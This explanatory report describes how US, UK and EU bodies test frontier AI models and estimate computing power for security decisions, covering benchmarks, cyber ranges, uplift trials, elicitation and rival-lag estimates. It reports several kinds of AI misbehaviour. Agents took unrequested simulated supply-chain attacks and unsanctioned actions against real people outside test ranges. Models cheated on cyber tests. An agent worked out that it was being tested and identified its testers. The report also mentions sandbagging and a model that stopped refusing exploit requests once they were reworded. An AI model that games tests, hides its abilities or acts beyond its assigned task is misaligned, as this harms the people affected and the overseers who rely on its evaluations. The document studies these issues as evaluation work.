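# How governments measure AI capabilities and computing power for security decisions

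## What governments measure and which decisions depend on it

Governments measure artificial intelligence mainly by testing what particular AI systems can do and by estimating how much computing power a developer has used or a country owns. Since 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have each set up an office whose duties include this work. The results bear on decisions such as whether security officials should try a new system before the public can, and how many advanced chips an American firm may sell to a buyer in the Gulf.

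### Basic terms

A model is the part of an AI product that does the computing. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the code that uses them to turn an input (a question, a picture, a software file) into an output. The parameters come from training, in which a program runs the model over enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Training a leading model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. People in the field call the most capable current models frontier models.

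Many developers keep their models' parameters on their own servers and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can download the model and run it. A government can test such a model without asking permission, but if the test reveals a danger, it cannot expect the developer to retrieve copies that others have downloaded.

An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it act over many steps towards a goal. It can run commands, search the web, or write and execute code, then use the results to choose its next step. An agent's performance depends on both the model and the software.

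A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls it "essentially a standardized test for AI." A capability evaluation is any test of what a model can do on defined tasks. It may use a benchmark, or experts may, for example, spend a week trying to get the model to do something difficult.

The usual unit of computing power is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s, which is easily confused with it, is a rate: the number of operations per second. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second have a combined speed of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Over 100 days at full speed (8.64 million seconds), they would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Real clusters run well below full speed, so an actual total would be smaller.

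### Four quantities that people confuse

Capability is what an individual model can do on defined tasks. It is distinct from what the model tends to do when a customer asks and from what its developer allows it to do.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, like the 8.6 × 10²⁵ above. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so legislators use compute as a stand-in for capability. The two are only loosely linked, because better data or methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, and a small model can learn a good deal from the outputs of a larger one.

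Compute stock is the total AI computing capacity that a company or country holds at a given time. It sets an upper limit on what the owner can train but determines little else. The owner of the 10,000 chips in the example could use them for the 100 days to train one model, to train ten models with a tenth of the training compute each, or to answer customers' questions and train nothing.

Security decisions depend on risk, meaning how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. No test measures risk directly. A model's knowledge of chemistry becomes dangerous only if someone with bad intentions can access the model, get an answer despite its safeguards, obtain the materials, and do the laboratory work.

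The DualChem benchmark illustrates the gap between measuring capability and measuring risk. Scale AI developed it in partnership with the US government's model-testing centre and published it in October 2026. Its 600 questions cover chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, including molecular design and synthesis procedures. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, and FedScoop reported that they were generally about 50% accurate, with the best reaching about 67%. These scores measure capability, but Scale also reported a finding about behaviour and safeguards: models that recognised a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to know how much "uplift" a novice gets, meaning help beyond what the person already knows. Uplift is closer to risk than accuracy is, but an accuracy score cannot measure it because it does not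 show how far the same novice would get with a textbook and a search engine.

Government testers often deliberately measure a model's capabilities separately from its safeguards. NIST said in a May 2026 notice, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing these versions is the right way to learn what a model could do in the worst case, such as after someone steals it or a user gets around its refusals. However, the score may overstate what an ordinary customer could get from the product on sale.

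### The bodies that do the measuring

The main American AI testing office has had three names in three years. The Biden administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023 (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023) and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. On June 3, 2025, the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of its published evaluations carry the name CAISI, so that is a convenient name for the office in any period.

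The 2025 change altered the institute's job. The Department of Commerce (2023) had asked it to help develop standards for safety and testing, work on authenticating AI-generated content and provide test environments for researchers. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. CAISI therefore both tests for danger and assesses a competition in which its own government takes part.

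The 2026 change seems to be one of vocabulary. On September 29, President Trump signed the order published on the White House site as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The full text, which the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The remit on NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with the new term substituted. An American agency's use of "SI system" does not mean that anyone has measured superhuman intelligence.

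CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

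A standards agency has few experts on nuclear material or military hacking, so the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) exists to bring them in from other parts of government. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it in November 2024, with the institute as chair. The first members came from the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Members jointly develop test methods, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

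The National Security Agency (NSA), one of the founding participants, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it knows a great deal about computer intrusion. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 has since given the NSA's director the job of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of cyber capability, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

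The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, including advanced AI chips. Like NIST, it is part of the Commerce Department, and the department's 2025 statement lists it among the bureaus CAISI is to collaborate with. The Commerce Secretary therefore oversees both CAISI, which compares American and Chinese models, and BIS, which licenses chip exports.

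The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It tests frontier models for the British government, often before release. It relies on developers' cooperation and cannot forbid a release. NIST lists joint work by CAISI and UK AISI among its notices.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a statute to enforce, unlike both institutes. Under the EU's AI Act, it supervises developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents from them and evaluate their models, and the Commission can fine them.

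### Four kinds of decision

| Decision | Quantity it relies on | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a model before release | Capability, above all in cyber operations, biology and chemistry | In the US, the NSA and partner agencies in classified tests and CAISI in unclassified ones; in Britain, UK AISI |
| Export control on chips | The compute stock of the buyer or the buyer's country | BIS, with CAISI assessing what foreign models can do |
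| Reporting duties set by a threshold | Training compute of one model | Usually the developer, which reports to a regulator such as the EU AI Office |
| Government purchasing | Capability and security on an agency's own work | The purchasing agencies and the General Services Administration, with methods from CAISI |

In the United States, "review" is less binding than the word may suggest. Mayer Brown notes that the June order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The government can test a model early if the developer agrees, and if the result is bad, it must rely largely on persuasion.

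Governments state export decisions in numbers of chips. For example, the US Department of Commerce allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. This cap limits how much computing power each company can add through the purchase, but not what models trained on the chips will be able to do. The department said the approvals would promote "continued American AI dominance", a forecast about markets and rivals that a chip count alone cannot confirm.

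Legislators tend to base reporting duties on training compute because a developer can calculate it before there is a finished model to test. But the regulator initially relies on the developer's own calculations, and a threshold in FLOP applies to models that used a lot of computation, whether or not they turn out to be dangerous.

Purchasing is the least dramatic of the four. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole federal government, runs a platform called USAi. GSA says employees can use it to try models before their agencies decide what to buy. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) reports that CAISI agreed in March 2026 to help design ways of evaluating performance and security in users' real work. An agency that buys a poor model will usually notice when its staff start using it, but an official who overestimates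 a rival's chip supply, or underestimates what a model can do for a hacker, may not find out for years, if at all.

### Who carries out an evaluation

News reports often call a result a "government evaluation" when the government played only a small part in it. Governments take part in evaluations in at least four ways, and these deserve different amounts of trust.

In an in-house evaluation, government staff choose the tasks, run the model and write up the findings. CAISI published such evaluations of two Chinese open-weight models in 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April according to NIST, and GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16. Anyone could download both models, so CAISI did not need either developer's cooperation. With a closed American model, the staff may do the same work, but only after the developer gives them access.

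An agency can also pay an outside firm to do the testing, while still setting the question and receiving the answer. Much then depends on whether the agency gets the full records of each test or only a summary, and whether it has anyone who can tell a careless test from a good one.

Scale and CAISI jointly built DualChem under a research agreement they announced in February 2025, of a type that lets government and business share research and development. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry, while the company contributed its experience in building tests. CAISI has since signed the same type of agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit.

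Finally, an official may cite a figure that a company or research group produced for its own purposes. The government has then neither set the question nor checked the answer, though readers who see the number in an official document can easily assume it did both. A company may also produce the result when the government helped develop the test, as with DualChem. Scale reported the 67% for the best models, so a minister who quoted that number would be quoting a company's result.

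### Three questions to ask of any figure

A headline about a "dangerous model" may be based on a capability score, an estimate of training compute, or the model's tendency to answer questions it should refuse. Each measure supports a different conclusion, and inferring risk from any of them requires further assumptions, which the people who publish the number do not always state.

The body that commissions an evaluation picks the subject and the comparison, and it usually has a use for the result. Scale has an interest too. Fenkell said that the company could "easily go build this over and over again" in other domains. Such interests are a reason to examine the choices that the evaluators made before testing began, though they do not make a figure wrong.

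Any competent laboratory can check a result by repeating the work if the model is open-weight and the tasks are published. Outsiders cannot fully repeat the DualChem test, because Scale withheld the data so that models could not have seen it beforehand. Even fewer people can check the testing behind some American decisions. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News reported the following month, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the White House had not released the document to the public.

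## Testing what a model can do

An official may worry that an AI model will help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a hospital's computers. No test can measure that risk directly, so specialists work out what an attacker would have to do, pick the steps a model might help with, and write tasks that resemble them. They also decide what counts as success. Evaluators then run the model on the tasks and average the results.

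Information is lost as a test is designed, scored and averaged. Designers tend to leave out anything illegal, slow or physical, although physical work is a major obstacle for people in chemistry and biology. The scoring rule may give credit for a partly completed attack. Averaging then hides which tasks the model solved, so two models that both score 50% may have different abilities. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST's draft guidance on the early part of this process, a four-stage method for building a test from an organisation's own objectives. In practice, security evaluators often use a test that someone else built for another purpose, which at least lets them compare a new model with older ones.

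### Question sets

The cheapest test is a list of questions with an answer key. One example is DualChem, a set of 600 questions. FedScoop reported that experts selected the questions and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. According to Scale, existing benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests, so it chose realistic chemistry questions whose purpose is ambiguous. A question might concern a synthesis process that could yield either a useful material or a dangerous one.

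The best of the roughly 30 models that Scale tested answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly. It is hard to say how worrying this is, because the score does not show whether the wrong answers fall on the steps where a real project would fail, and nobody has established an accuracy at which chemical knowledge becomes dangerous. Officials can still use the scores to rank models or to see whether next year's models do better.

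The format of a test's questions also affects what its score shows. WMDP-Chem is a public multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 62.4% for the model Beam and 78.2% for GLM-5.3, a successor to the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Each question has four options, so random guessing would earn 25%. If a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75. On this simple assumption, Beam knows about 50% of the answers and GLM-5.3 about 71%. The evaluator only checks which answer the model rates as most probable, so the model never has to write out a procedure or handle a follow-up question. A higher score therefore does not by itself demonstrate an operational weapons capability, as the report cautions.

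Question sets also become less informative as models improve. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), five models scored between 90% and 96% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with errors of about two points each. A test on which all the models score this high can hardly distinguish between them. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026), Ellison, Lee and colleagues found that many of the biology tasks they examined were also no longer informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that experts think are most relevant to real risks.

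### Agent tasks

An agent task gives the model a computer to use and scores what it produces. CAISI used several such tests on GLM-5.2 in July 2026.

ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can write exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do what an attacker wants. It covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. Sixteen markers record how far it gets, from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code. The score is the percentage of available markers that the model reaches across all the flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, but it might have reached mostly the easier markers, so its score does not show that it could take control of V8 through one flaw in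 five.

PortBench, an unpublished CAISI benchmark, measures how well a model can rewrite command-line tools in a different programming language. The score is the highest percentage of hidden test cases that the rewritten tool passes. The test is useful because rewriting these tools, though not a security concern itself, takes the same general software skill as many other tasks, including cyberattacks.

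SWE-bench Verified, the third test in the table, is public. It asks models to fix problems that people reported in real software projects.

| Model | ExploitBench (%) | PortBench (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 75.3 ± 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | no score | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 73.6 ± 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
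| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |

The number after each ± is a standard error, a measure of how much the score would vary by chance. The combined error for a comparison of two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. On PortBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro leads GLM-5.2 by 2.1 points with a combined error of about 7, so the result is no reason to think either model is better. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview leads GLM-5.2 by 35.8 points with a combined error of about 1.4, a lead that chance cannot plausibly explain.

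These errors do not account for the choice of test. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by six points on SWE-bench Verified but loses to it by 17 on PortBench, although both tests are supposed to measure software engineering. Someone who saw only one column would wrongly conclude that the same model leads in the other.

### Simulated networks

Real intrusions take many steps across many machines, and an early mistake can ruin the later steps. To test whether a model can carry out such an attack, evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated network that the model tries to take over. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. UK AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person about 20 hours.

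Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the range. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a different range, "Cooling Tower", which centres on the systems that control industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

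UK AISI later received a newer version of the same model. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts at each, the usual exact method gives wide 95% confidence intervals for the success rates, roughly 26% to 88% for "The Last Ones" and 7% to 65% for "Cooling Tower". The improvement on "The Last Ones" could easily be luck, though the first completions of "Cooling Tower" make a real improvement more likely. Both versions were called Mythos Preview, so a government that had recorded only the April result under that name would soon have had an outdated figure.

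### Human trials

A human trial compares people who have a model's help with people who do not. It is the most direct way to measure uplift, but the slowest.

In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices did hands-on biology in a wet laboratory. On the main endpoint, 5.2% of those with help from AI models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people against five, so one more success in the AI group would have erased the difference. A rough 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the help might have cut the success rate to a fifth or nearly tripled it. The trial found no sign that the models helped with the whole job, but it was too small to rule out an effect that would matter for security. It also used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

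Novices did much better with AI on biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM novice uplift on dual-use in silico biology tasks* (2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Some tasks took up to 13 hours. Experts with only the internet had attempted four of the benchmarks, and the novices with models beat them on three.

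One explanation for the contrast is that a model can supply knowledge but not practical skill. That seems plausible to me for laboratory work, but the two studies differ in their tasks and measures, so their results cannot establish this explanation.

### Getting the best out of a model

The results of all these tests depend on the evaluator as well as the model, because evaluators differ in elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, effort and spending. In a joint exercise on testing agents, UK AISI and its partners started from an earlier finding that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

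An evaluator begins with the scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions, runs its commands and returns the results. CAISI used a simple general-purpose scaffold for most agent tasks and tuned it for ExploitBench to match the benchmark's public version. Instructions can affect a model's score even when they contain no help with the problem. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, to request an explanation, an exact answer and a statement of confidence. Without this prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower. On one of these tests, based on the Stanford Math Tournament, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and came second among the five models, but a 5% drop would have put it last.

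Evaluators also set a token budget, which limits how many tokens a model may use before they stop the attempt. Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes. CAISI allowed one million tokens for PortBench and half a million for SWE-bench Verified, counting input tokens at a reduced rate. On ExploitBench, it limited each attempt to 300 messages. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on its ranges.

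Models solve more cyber tasks when they have larger token budgets. UK AISI and Irregular, a security-testing company, studied this on their private tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

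These attempts averaged about $10 each and never reached $60, but evaluations become expensive because they need many tasks and several attempts at each. A later UK AISI study covered seven benchmarks, and The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* put the gain from more computing time at up to 25%, with notable gains in cybersecurity and software development. However, UK AISI notes that results from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, suggest that some software tasks do not benefit in the same way. METR (2026) offers a sensible rule, which is to report the plain score if extra spending barely changes it and otherwise to use a measure that takes the spending into account.

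Retries raise a model's chance of success. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 30% success rate per attempt, that chance is 66% in three attempts and 97% in ten. These higher figures apply to an attacker who can try again without consequences, while the 30% figure applies to one whose first failure alerts the victim. Some published scores are averages and others report the best of several attempts, so readers have to check which kind they are looking at.

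Finally, the evaluator decides which safeguards to leave on. Some are part of the model itself, which is trained to refuse certain requests. Others are separate system-level software, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions. CAISI measured the capabilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards off but the models' own refusals in place. It also left GLM-5.2's refusals in place, although people who download an open-weight model may be able to remove them. Refusals could in principle have lowered GLM-5.2's scores, but they probably had little effect on ExploitBench, because GLM-5.2 never refused in a separate safeguards test that used ten of the benchmark's tasks.

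### Why a score is a lower bound

A model's capability is defined here as the highest score that any available elicitation method could produce, so its score under one method cannot exceed its capability, apart from luck. Building a working exploit under fair conditions shows that a model has the skill, but a model that fails may still have it, because the evaluator may have stopped it too soon, worded the task badly or given it a broken tool.

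Evaluators find problems with a test by reading the records of what the model did. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 of these records and found refusals and faults in the use of tools, both of which can lower a pass rate even when the model is able to do the task. Token limits can also make a model look less capable than it is. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in one UK AISI set every time, and without the limit it also solved the sixth every time. UK AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over several years, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do.

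CAISI also acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and thinks the likely causes are its system prompt, scaffold and token budget. GLM-5.2's score of 75.3% is therefore best read as showing that the model can solve at least about 75% of the tasks in CAISI's set-up, not as an upper limit on its ability to fix software.

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do, so the gap between two models' scores may be larger or smaller than the real gap in capability. Suppose a Chinese model scores 40% but could reach 60% with better elicitation, while an American model scores 75% and could reach 80%. The measured gap is 35 points, but the real one is 20. Using scores to estimate how many months a rival is behind therefore requires similarly effective elicitation for both models. This is harder to arrange than identical settings, because a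 prompt that suits one model may hold another back.

A score can also overstate the skill being tested if the model reaches the goal by breaking the rules. UK AISI looked for such cheating in its cyber tests, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. UK AISI reviews the records by hand before it publishes capability results and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated them.

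### Leaked questions and recognised tests

Contamination can also make a score too high. It occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or their answers, much as a student might see an exam in advance. This can happen by accident, because developers collect training data in bulk from the internet, where public benchmarks and discussions of them are common.

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly less capable than the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that CAISI created and describes as uncontaminated. In the table, GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by less than 6 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 36 on the unpublished PortBench. Contamination could explain this difference. A simpler possible explanation is that PortBench is harder and leaves stronger models more room to pull ahead, and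 the scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose questions developers never see. DualChem is one example. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. CAISI already had private benchmarks, built with universities and other federal agencies, and used them in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

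In July, NIST (2026) also announced a general platform for held-out testing, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. Outside organisations supply data and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and none tests a capability for weapons or hacking. The design is promising, but the platform started with results from only one model. In its road map, NIST envisages hundreds of tests and enough security to hold sensitive but unclassified data.

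The questions in a private test may not stay secret once they are used. CAISI accesses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so the questions go to computers the government does not control. They then stay secret only if the companies involved do not keep them or train on them.

Even when a model has never seen the questions, it may be able to tell that it is being tested. UK AISI put an agent called OpenClaw inside a closed testing environment to see what it could learn. In April 2026, AISI reported that the agent had identified the institute by name, inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity, despite initial countermeasures. The experiment does not show that an agent has changed its answers because of such information.

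If a model deliberately does badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging, its score is still a valid lower bound on its capability, though a useless one. Tests of behaviour provide no such bound, because a model that acts carefully when it recognises a test may not do so in ordinary use.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Propensity is what a model tends to do in a given situation without being asked. In a capability test, evaluators tell the model to attack something and measure how well it does. In a propensity test, they give the model a different task, leave a harmful option open and count how often the model takes it.

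UK AISI ran a test of this second kind on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, before its release. The harmful option was a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. The test was simulated, with OpenAI's cyber filters off. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and the targets were outside the assigned task. AISI announced in September 2026 that Astra carried out these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

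Astra completed supply-chain attacks 4.6 times as often as Sol, but skill could explain much of that gap, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more inclined Astra is to attack. The probability that a model completes an attack is the probability that it tries multiplied by the probability that it succeeds once it has started. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded 59% of the time on long cyber scenarios, against 27% for Sol. If the same ratio held for supply-chain attacks, skill would account for a factor of about 2.2 and more frequent attempts for a factor of about 2.1. This is only an illustration, because Irregular tested different scenarios.

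Propensity also varies with the situation. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. This can be true alongside the earlier finding, since a model that handles email carefully won't necessarily be as careful during a hacking exercise. Wording alone can also make a large difference. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it wrote exploits without a single refusal when the prompts presented the same kind of work as a technical task.

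A capability test can reveal a model's propensities by accident. UK AISI reported that while it was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs, some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations outside the ranges. OpenAI noted that the agents had live internet access and no explicit instructions on how they could use it, which UK AISI regards as a possible contributing cause. The incident is therefore a poor measure of how often a properly instructed agent would do the same.

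Capability is the better guide to what a thief could do with a stolen model. A company that plans to run an agent on its own network also needs to know the model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave.

### From a score to a threat

Officials who treat a high score as evidence of a threat rely, usually without saying so, on an argument like this:

1. The tasks resemble what an attacker would have to do.
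2. The elicitation was adequate.
3. The attacker lacks other means of doing the same thing.
4. Therefore, the model makes a serious attack easier.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that evaluators state who the attacker is, what that person already has, which obstacle the model removes, and how much faster or easier the attack becomes. Few of the scores above come with that information.

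**Resemblance** is the weakest premise for most tests. DualChem tests one part of making a weapon, which is knowing some chemistry. ExploitBench is closer to a real attack because it uses actual flaws in widely used software. However, the model receives the patch that fixes each flaw, so the test resembles attacking users who have not yet installed an update rather than finding a flaw that nobody knows about.

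UK AISI's ranges come closer to a whole attack, but they have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. The attacker also starts with access to the network. UK AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it network access. Irregular's results suggest that the lack of defenders matters. Astra scored 100% on both network attack and vulnerability exploitation, up from 94% and 85% for Sol. On evasion, the skill a defended network would test, it scored 52%, against 51% for Sol.

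Some researchers try to make their scoring reflect real misuse. *CyberDualEval* (2026) uses 430 tasks across three phases, from analysing a flaw to writing an exploit, and scores each answer by how much it reduces the remaining effort needed for misuse. This is closer to what an official wants to know than the percentage of correct answers, but it still depends on someone's judgement of how much effort remains.

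**Adequate elicitation** matters most when the score is low. Before concluding that a model is safe, an official needs to know that better prompts or a larger budget would not have changed the result. Cyber tests give reason to doubt this, since Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. When the score is high, the official needs to know whether an attacker could match the evaluator's methods, including access to a model without its system-level safeguards.

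Whether a test is adequate depends on the attacker. In the on-screen biology study, models working alone often did better than novices working with them, so the novices were not using the models to their full capability. This doesn't weaken the study's predictions about untrained criminals, who would presumably make the same mistakes, but it is a serious flaw when predicting what a government laboratory could do. The wet-laboratory trial has the same limitation.

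**Other means** receive the least attention. In a personal blog post, *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley (2026) calculated that a human expert could complete UK AISI's 32-step attack more cheaply, quickly and reliably than Mythos Preview could at April's prices. If so, a criminal group that already employed such experts had little to gain from the model. Groups that cannot find an expert willing to break the law, or that want to attack many companies at once, could still benefit.

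The calculation also goes out of date quickly. Irregular calculates cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. The newer version of Mythos Preview, which kept the same product name, succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. If each attempt costs the same, that halves the cost per success, although ten attempts per version are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

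The other means available to an attacker include other AI models. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so a restricted American model with the same cyber skill would add little to what an attacker can already get. An evaluator can compare the two models' skill by running both on the same tasks. Measuring what people can do without any model requires a control group. The February wet-laboratory trial had one, but its main result is based on about nine successes.

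## Expressing a rival's position as months behind

A 44% score on PortBench is of little use to an official deciding whether to allow chip exports. A lag in months is easier to act on because it seems to indicate how long a lead will last. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, eight months behind American models. CAISI reduced each model's results to a single number, then looked for the date when American models had reached V4 Pro's number.

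### Putting models on one scale

CAISI compares models using item response theory because averaging their benchmark scores would not be enough. Some models have not been run on every test, and 50% on a hard test may show more ability than 90% on an easy one. Psychologists developed the theory to deal with the same problem in schools, where students sit different exams. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as exam questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* describes the theory as a way to distinguish true ability from test difficulty.

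It uses the simplest version of the theory, the one-parameter logistic model:

*p* = σ(θ − δ)

- *p* is the probability that a given model solves a given task.
- θ (theta) is the model's capability.
- δ (delta) is the task's difficulty, on the same scale as θ. It is the "one parameter" that describes a task.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

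A model whose capability θ equals a task's difficulty δ has a 50% chance of solving it. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal e raised to the power θ − δ, so raising θ by a fixed amount multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so CAISI finds the values that best fit a table of each model's results on each task. Tasks that only strong models solve are rated as difficult, and models that solve difficult tasks are rated as capable. The May fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, with five domains weighted equally and the benchmarks within each domain weighted equally. The July fit, for GLM-5.2, covered 35 models and 15 benchmarks. These were the nine that CAISI reported for GLM-5.2 and six older ones, such as Cybench and Humanity's Last Exam.

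CAISI then converts θ to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In a hypothetical example, a rival's model is 200 points behind the leader, so its odds are lower by a factor of √10, or about 3.16. If the leader solves a task 60% of the time, its odds are 1.5. The rival's odds are then 1.5/3.16, or about 0.47, which is a success rate of about 32%.

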